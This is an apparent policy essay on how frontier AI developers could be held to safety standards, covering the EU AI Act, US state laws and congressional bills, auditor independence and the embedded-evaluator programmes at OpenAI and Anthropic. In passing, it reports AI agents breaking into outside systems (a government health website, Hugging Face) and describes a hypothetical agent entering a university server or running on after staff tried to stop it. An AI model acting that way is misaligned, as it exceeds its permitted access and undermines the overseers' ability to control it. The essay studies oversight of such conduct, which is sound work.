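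Even with this support, a private body's powers are limited. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business at once, and the court thought a private organisation probably could not have that power without prior government review. A law that let an AI body shut a developer out of the market might need a similar review.

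In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an AI watchdog modelled on FINRA, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The version that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are now planning lacks the legal backing that FINRA has.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | FINRA | Voluntary AI body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
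| Why companies join | To belong to the trade association | Insurance, and pressure from other operators | The law requires it | Reputation and influence over the rules |
| Who inspects | Each company itself | Institute staff and engineers from other plants | FINRA staff | Auditors or testers whom the company lets in |
| Strongest penalty of its own | Expulsion | A bad rating, which can raise premiums | A fine, a bar or expulsion | Expulsion |
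| Public authority behind it | Ordinary environmental agencies | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | SEC | No dedicated federal regulator |

A voluntary AI body could not require developers to join. It would also lack the power to obtain records from a company that refuses, and penalties that a company cannot escape by resigning, unless it wrote these into its members' contracts. Those contracts would not bind a developer that never joined.

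### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden administration carried no penalties. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024.

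The research team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, or had a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. A company scored a point only if it had itself published evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

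The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. The six highest scorers were the six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. This doesn't show that membership raised their scores, since they were mostly large developers to which the commitments clearly applied, and all six had been among the first to sign.

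Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the lower figure fits the company scores they describe. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared nonpublic information with the government, but every company published something about what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is misleading because many companies got the points without making models that generate either.

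A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, since it may have had good security without disclosing it, and the commitments mostly did not require companies to publish evidence. The scores also don't measure what the companies would have done without signing. But the weak results on security are what one might expect from a promise that nobody could check. Vague wording made checking harder, since a commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" could mean almost anything.

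The study covers nothing after 2024, and no later assessment seems to have repeated its scoring. The closest substitute is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its reviewers graded developers on a wider set of safety practices, and the best grade in both 2025 editions was C+. The two measures are too different to show whether companies got better at keeping their promises.

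### Fines and audits already in law

The European Union can fine frontier developers directly. Since 2 August 2025 the AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to document them. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that don't comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

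EU legislators outlined these duties and set both dates, giving developers a year to adjust before they could be fined. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote a more detailed code of practice after consulting developers and others. Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused in July 2025. The duties in the law still apply to Meta, which must show by other means that it meets them, whereas a purely voluntary body could not compel a developer that refused to take part.

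The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements, but several states have passed laws, which Tam describes in *United States*. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

California's law sets a date for safety frameworks and lists the subjects they must cover, but each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. If a developer fails to follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes it riskier to publish a strict framework and ignore it, but like the accord's audits, it also rewards a developer for promising little.

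The penalties are also too small. A $1 million fine will not deter a developer that saves tens of millions of dollars by releasing a model a month early, although the bad publicity might worry it more. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but even the larger fine is small for a company of that size.

Illinois's audits should make it easier to discover violations. Tam describes them as compliance audits, so the auditors will presumably check whether companies follow the law and their own frameworks.

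According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging in American states and elsewhere on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. How California enforces its law may therefore influence other governments, as Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*.

### Australia's plan of November 2026

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would make safety rules compulsory for every frontier AI company operating in the country. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, describes six duties. Companies would have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. A new regulator would enforce the rules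 with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

The government and parliament would write the main requirements. The government has not set a starting date, the size of the penalties or the threshold at which a company counts as a frontier developer, and it has not defined "rapidly".

The announcement accompanied the findings of a review into the OpenAI agent that entered a government health website. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include considering compulsory reporting with deadlines and exploring limits on how the government may use a company's reports against it. Piper Alderman points out that the plan for frontier companies did not mention such limits. Without them, a developer that finds its own serious incident would have to give evidence to the authority that can punish it, though very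 broad limits could let a company escape punishment by reporting what it did.

### Three bills in the US Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None of the current versions would override stricter state laws.

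Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. The bill would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days from enactment to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish and follow a framework and hire an outside auditor. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the minimum requirements would be due by 28 August and the frameworks by 1 March 2028.

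This is a better sequence than the White House accord's, because companies would have about six months to study the requirements before they had to meet them. But Congress would set a date that depends on an agency finishing on time, as EU legislators did with their standards bodies. The bill reduces that risk somewhat by listing the subjects of a framework in the law itself, so a company could start without the agency's details.

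The requirements would still leave a lot to developers. Each would identify its own risk thresholds, and the yearly audit would check whether it had followed its own framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed outside organisation would also assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model with expected benefits of $30 billion and a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $20 billion. A developer could therefore defend a dangerous model by predicting enormous benefits.

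The bill's scope could also become too narrow. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The July text lets the under secretary raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

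The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Broadband Breakfast reports that the original would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports, while the revision would leave stricter state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. That is consistent with the July approach, in which the government decides what a framework must discuss but not how safe a model must be.

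Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, the same day that the White House and six companies set dates for their voluntary accord. The bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. A licence has an advantage over a fine because the developer has to show that a model is safe before anyone uses it. But a slow or understaffed regulator would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

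Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy proposed the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline on 19 November that included civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. A discussion draft followed in early December. Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself", though stockbrokers and nuclear operators partly police themselves under public regulators.

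Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest bill. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended things their models did to third parties, so a victim such as Hugging Face would have a clearer claim.

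The draft would also let CAISI, the federal body that tests models, require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a given level of human oversight. Under part of the wording, companies would specify the bounds, so a developer might propose its own. The rule's effect would then depend largely on whether CAISI could reject bounds that were too loose.

| Measure | Who writes the requirement | Who sets the date | Main public power |
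|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | EU legislators in outline; experts in a voluntary code | EU legislators: duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's law | Legislature in outline, each developer in detail | Legislature: January 2026 | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois's audit law | Legislature; developers through their own frameworks | Legislature: audits from 2028 | Compulsory independent audit |
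| Australia's plan | Government and parliament | Not yet decided | "Significant penalties" |
| FRONTIER, July text | Commerce Department sets the minimum, each developer writes its framework | Congress: one year after enactment | Suspension in an emergency; civil or criminal penalties |
| MONITOR | New Commerce Department regulator | Congress, in the final text | Refusal to approve a release |
| SAFE AI, draft | Commerce Department and CAISI | Congress: mostly 18 months after enactment | Blocked release, civil penalties and emergency orders |

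### Gaps in scope, capacity and timing

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have applied to the incident that prompted it, the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

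Enforcement also depends on having enough competent staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing another blueprint for federal testing, warned that compulsory assessments would have force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also suggested that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. This supports SAFE's approach over the other two bills, if Congress funds it. The institute thought liability for severe harm would create consequences for breaching the other duties, but the blueprint stated it only as a principle.

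Some developers want the government to have these powers. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed measures including independent safety tests and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. His support may help a bill pass, though it could also give Anthropic more influence over the details.

None of the bills had become law by early December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) points out that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain because Democrats will control Congress from January while a Republican remains in the White House. Even if SAFE became law on 1 March 2027, most of it would not apply until September 2028. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, but it is poorly suited to routine failures, such as a company hiring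 its auditor late or leaving an incident out of its records.

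## Designs that keep an industry standard credible

An industry standard is credible if outsiders have good reason to believe that its requirements are adequate, that companies will meet its deadlines, and that failures will become known. Public penalties help, but an industry body can also earn some of this trust through how it makes decisions and checks companies. Each safeguard has drawbacks, and most of the evidence comes from older industries.

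### Writing the requirement

When companies control the board of the body that governs them, they can keep its requirements weak or unenforced. This happened at the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many large Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The association agreed to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry and to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

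The gap between prices narrowed, but lawsuits, bad publicity and new SEC trading rules came at about the same time, so the new board wasn't responsible for all of the change. An independent majority also needs its own technical staff and a budget that member companies can't cut every year, so they should commit their fees several years ahead.

Voting rules can give one group a veto even when the board is independent. In 2019 certificate authorities blocked shorter certificate lifetimes by 20 votes to 11, although every browser maker that voted was in favour. If authorities, browser makers and website owners had each held a third of the voting weight, and a proposal had needed more than half of the total, the ballot would have passed with support from 15% of website owners. In DigiCert's customer poll, 19% did not oppose the change, which could have been enough. This rule would have removed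 the authorities' veto, but it would also have imposed the change on many people who didn't want it and would have had to do the work.

An AI standards body could have a twelve-member committee with four seats for developers. If a rule needs seven votes to pass, the developers can neither pass nor block one alone. If it needs nine, the four can block any rule by voting together. A rule that all four oppose may be unworkable, so the committee should have to publish an answer to their objections before it votes.

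Companies also need a way to challenge how the body applies a rule. Hydrolevel had no chance to reply before the engineering society sent out the letter that its competitor used against it. An appeals panel without competitors' employees would reduce this risk, but a company with many lawyers could use appeals to put off complying. Setting a time limit on appeals and keeping the rule in force while the panel decides both help prevent this.

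Even a well-written requirement goes out of date. ANSI expects standards bodies to confirm, revise or withdraw each American National Standard within five years, which is too slow for AI. A yearly review would suit definitions and tests better, though every review gives companies another chance to weaken the text. The old version should stay in force until the standards body adopts a new one, so a deadlock doesn't leave the industry without a rule.

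### Setting dates that hold

A shared deadline stops the slowest company from delaying everyone, but some companies will have good reasons to need more time. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, allowed for this when it phased out methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to kill soil pests. Developed countries had to stop using it by 2005, except for "critical uses" with no feasible alternative. Countries applied for these exceptions, a panel of experts reviewed the applications, and the treaty's members published those they approved.

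The United States received exceptions equal to about 37% of its 1991 consumption for 2005, and this fell below 1% by 2016. Critics reasonably complained that the early exceptions were too generous and rewarded growers who had been slow to look for alternatives. But the exceptions were public and expired unless renewed, so growers had to keep justifying the delay. An AI standards body could likewise publish a reason and an end date for each exception it grants to companies that are late to comply.

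A public register of each company's dates would stop companies from quietly changing them. It should keep the old date when a company announces a new one, and record any date the company misses. In the United States, a public register of clinical trials let outsiders count late and missing results and name the sponsors, but it did not by itself make most sponsors report on time. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results there, normally within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials in a 2020 study in *The Lancet*. They found that only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all, and that the government had not fined anyone.

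Companies may respond to a register by choosing late dates they are sure to meet. The body can limit this by setting a latest date for all companies and publishing which ones were ready early.

Drafters also need a deadline and a reason to meet it. When the European standards for the AI Act ran late, companies got more time. A 1984 US law on hazardous waste instead gave industry a strong reason to want standards finished on time. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards for hundreds of wastes. If a waste had no standard by 8 May 1990, companies could no longer dispose of it on land. The agency issued the last large group of standards by the deadline, but it gave companies up to two more years for some wastes because there were too few places to treat them.

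A law could impose a strict government reporting rule if an AI industry body has not agreed on its own by a certain date. A voluntary body could agree in advance that its independent members' draft takes effect if the full committee has not agreed by a deadline. Either backstop might produce a crude rule, and it discourages delay only if the people who can delay the drafting would dislike that rule.

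### The Gujarat audit experiment

An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason not to report the client's failures. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India.

Gujarat required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state's environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under a new system, which ran for two years. It differed from the old one in several ways:

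- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than the usual market price.
- Independent technicians returned to some of the factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

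The factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters made most of the reduction. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator tended to close factories only in extreme cases.

The experiment changed auditors' assignment, pay and checking together, so it can't show how much each change contributed. If the higher fee produced much of the effect, a body that assigned auditors at random but paid them badly might get weaker results.

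Some separate evidence supports checking the auditors. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some foreign governments have kept its inspectors out. In a 2016 paper, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways.

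### Applying the experiment to AI

Gujarat could assign pollution auditors at random because the job was fairly standard and the state had enough auditors. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model, and their skills differ. A specialist in biological weapons would be a poor choice to investigate runaway agents. A neutral body could still choose at random among the organisations that are qualified for a particular audit and have no conflict of interest, as long as there are at least two.

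A common fund can work even with few auditors. If all the developers pay into it and a neutral body pays the auditors, no auditor loses income by criticising the company it is examining. But auditors also need access, and with only a few frontier developers, losing access to one is serious. The neutral body, rather than the developer, should therefore decide when an engagement ends.

Checking an AI auditor's accuracy is harder than checking an auditor's in Gujarat, where a second technician could measure the same chimney. Two competent AI auditors might disagree about whether a model is deceptive, and no measurement could establish which is right. A neutral body could partly address this by planting faults. For example, it might add records of ten invented incidents to a copy of a company's logs and count how many the auditor finds. This would test only some of an auditor's skills, but those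 are the most important ones for incident reporting.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The White House accord's signatories are due to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. OpenAI has already chosen some organisations to examine its work as "embedded" evaluators, whose staff work inside the company and see some of its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that the main advantage is earlier access. Outside evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before release, and tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

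Short visits also have limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated that incident at OpenAI had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced the first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It connected the programme to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table draws on the assessors' own announcements and on passages of OpenAI's post that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

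| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's internal workings | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
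| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Chooses its own priorities within that run; a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks from early December; cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions for an outside assessor working within a developer. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report and hears disputes. Transluce will tell the public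 which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

The publication terms in OpenAI's new agreement with Apollo are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the new agreement lets OpenAI withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

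Critics complained mainly about access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi reports that Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

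These conditions could discourage an employee from reporting a problem. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. He and his former colleagues have a grievance against the company, but they also know how it dealt with outside investigators.

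Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. thezvi noted that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and to have OpenAI confirm things they learn informally. OpenAI is right that there are no standards, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had said the same in September. But OpenAI could have offered more access without a standard. Transluce describes its access as not comparable to an employee's.

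The dispute continued after the programme began. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a broader project covering training, evaluations and internal use. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but if its report is right, Apollo may be unable to reach a firm conclusion. Even so, Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work in public has already proved useful.

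OpenAI's programme compares best with the Gujarat system on pay, at least at Transluce, but OpenAI still chooses the assessors, and nobody has announced plans to repeat their work. Goodfire seems closer to a contractor than an auditor, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Its work may well make models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust what OpenAI says about them.

### Anthropic's evaluators and a state registry

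Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month before OpenAI announced its programme. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

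Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest, and gives its other evaluators less access. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Reuters had reported shortly beforehand that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and that Anthropic became more open during the negotiations. Access that depends on negotiation could also shrink when the next agreement is due.

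Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the developer they examine or depend on it financially. Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture will test that principle. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic, but the people who run its AI evaluation business may find it hard to judge such an important partner harshly.

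Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the government examiners who work permanently inside large American banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He thinks six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The comparison is also weak because Anthropic chose METR, while bank examiners work for a public agency and banks can't choose them.

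California's AB 1405, in the version the state Assembly passed in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. The bill also includes rules against conflicts of interest. A registry would help a hospital or an insurer check whether an auditor has a bad record, and it would be harder for developers to control than a list drawn up by the planned Standards Authority. But enrolment does not prove competence, and a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor in the registry and pay it directly. The state could go further by assigning auditors from the registry and collecting their fees from developers.

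### A 72-hour rule from draft to repair

Suppose a neutral body with the twelve-seat committee starts writing an incident-reporting rule for six developers in January 2027. Its first draft covers any unauthorised access by a model. A developer objects that this would include an agent opening the wrong employee's calendar, so the committee limits the rule to systems outside the company. Three of the four developer representatives still vote no, but the rule passes nine to three.

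The body publishes the rule on 1 April. A developer must report within 72 hours of an employee first identifying that a model has entered an outside system without permission or has kept running after staff tried to stop it. The latest starting date is 1 October 2027, and each developer must publish its own date by 1 May. Two choose 1 June, three choose 1 September, and the last, Company F, chooses 1 October.

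One of the early companies then buys a startup that keeps its logs in a different system. The company asks for a three-month extension that covers only the startup. The body agrees and publishes the reason and the new date, 1 January 2028, in the register.

In January 2028 the body chooses an auditor for Company F by lot and pays it from a common fund. The auditor compares every report F filed with the earliest internal record of the same incident. It then checks a random 150 of the 5,000 alerts from F's monitoring software for incidents that F never reported. If 100 of the 5,000 alerts were unreported incidents, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. With only ten, the chance would fall to about 26%. So the auditor also stages a harmless break-in on a server of its own to see whether F notices and reports it.

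The comparison shows that F reported an incident four days late. On the morning of Monday 15 November, F reported that an agent had entered a university's server, and gave 13 November as the date of discovery. But one of F's engineers had described the break-in in an internal message at 10 a.m. on Monday 8 November, so the 72 hours ended at 10 a.m. on Thursday 11 November.

F appeals, arguing that an engineer's message is only a suspicion and that discovery happened on Saturday, when its security team confirmed the break-in. This is reasonable, because a rule that counts every suspicion as discovery would produce many false alarms. The panel, which includes nobody from a competing developer, rejects the appeal within 30 days because the engineer had named the server and described how the agent got in. The register now shows that F missed the deadline by four days and has until 31 March to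 fix the cause.

F changes its software so that this kind of message immediately alerts the people who file reports. In March the auditor stages another break-in on a Friday evening, and F reports it after 31 hours. The body marks the failure as resolved but leaves it in the register. At the yearly review, it adds guidance for all six companies on the difference between a suspicion and a discovery. If F had refused to make the repair, the body could have withdrawn its certificate or sent the evidence to a public regulator, if one existed with the power to act.

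The outcome could be quite different if the developers controlled every step.

| Step | Neutral body | Developers in control |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Covers any unauthorised entry into an outside system | F limits "serious" to incidents that harm someone, so the university's case may not count |
| Date | No later than 1 October unless the body publishes an exception | F sets a date in 2028 and can move it |
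| Auditor | Chosen by lot and paid from a common fund | F chooses and pays an auditor, and can replace it next year |
| Evidence | All alerts and internal messages about incidents | F provides a selection |
| Dispute | A panel without competitors decides | F decides what "discovery" means |
| Public record | The missed deadline stays in the register | F announces that it has a reporting process |

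Company F might still report the break-in, because it is honest or fears the university will find out. But if it did not report it, it could truthfully say it had followed its own standard.

### Speed, security and small companies

In the example, the rule takes three months to write and another six to reach its latest date. Developers could release several models in that time. A standards body could shorten this delay by starting with an existing text. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board adopted the accounting profession's auditing standards on an interim basis in April 2003, so it had rules almost at once and could replace them gradually. But some of those interim standards were still in use two decades later, so an AI body that borrows the developers' practices should give them an expiry date.

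Developers also reasonably worry that audits will expose security details. A register can name the company, the rule and the length of a delay without explaining how an agent broke in. Details of a weakness can wait until the company has fixed it, which OpenAI asks for in its principles for outside assessors, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). The request is sensible if the delay in publishing has a limit, since a company could otherwise keep a finding secret by never finishing the repair. Redactions need a limit as well, and a neutral body could read the complete report to judge whether each was necessary. The number of readers should stay small because each one gives spies another person to target.

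The cost of audits could favour large companies. A $3 million audit is 0.015% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year, but 6% for one that earns $50 million. The same problem arose in the United States after Congress required auditors in 2002 to examine listed companies' financial controls, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies. Exemptions can give companies a reason to stay small, though. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that companies that did not yet have to comply invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders, apparently to remain small enough to avoid the rule.

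A small developer with a dangerous model needs an audit as much as a large one does, so it makes more sense to reduce its bill than to exempt it. Suppose five developers earn $20 billion each, a sixth earns $50 million, and each audit costs $3 million, for a total of $18 million. If a common fund charges each company in proportion to its revenue, the small one pays about $9,000. The other five may well object to paying for nearly all of a competitor's audit.
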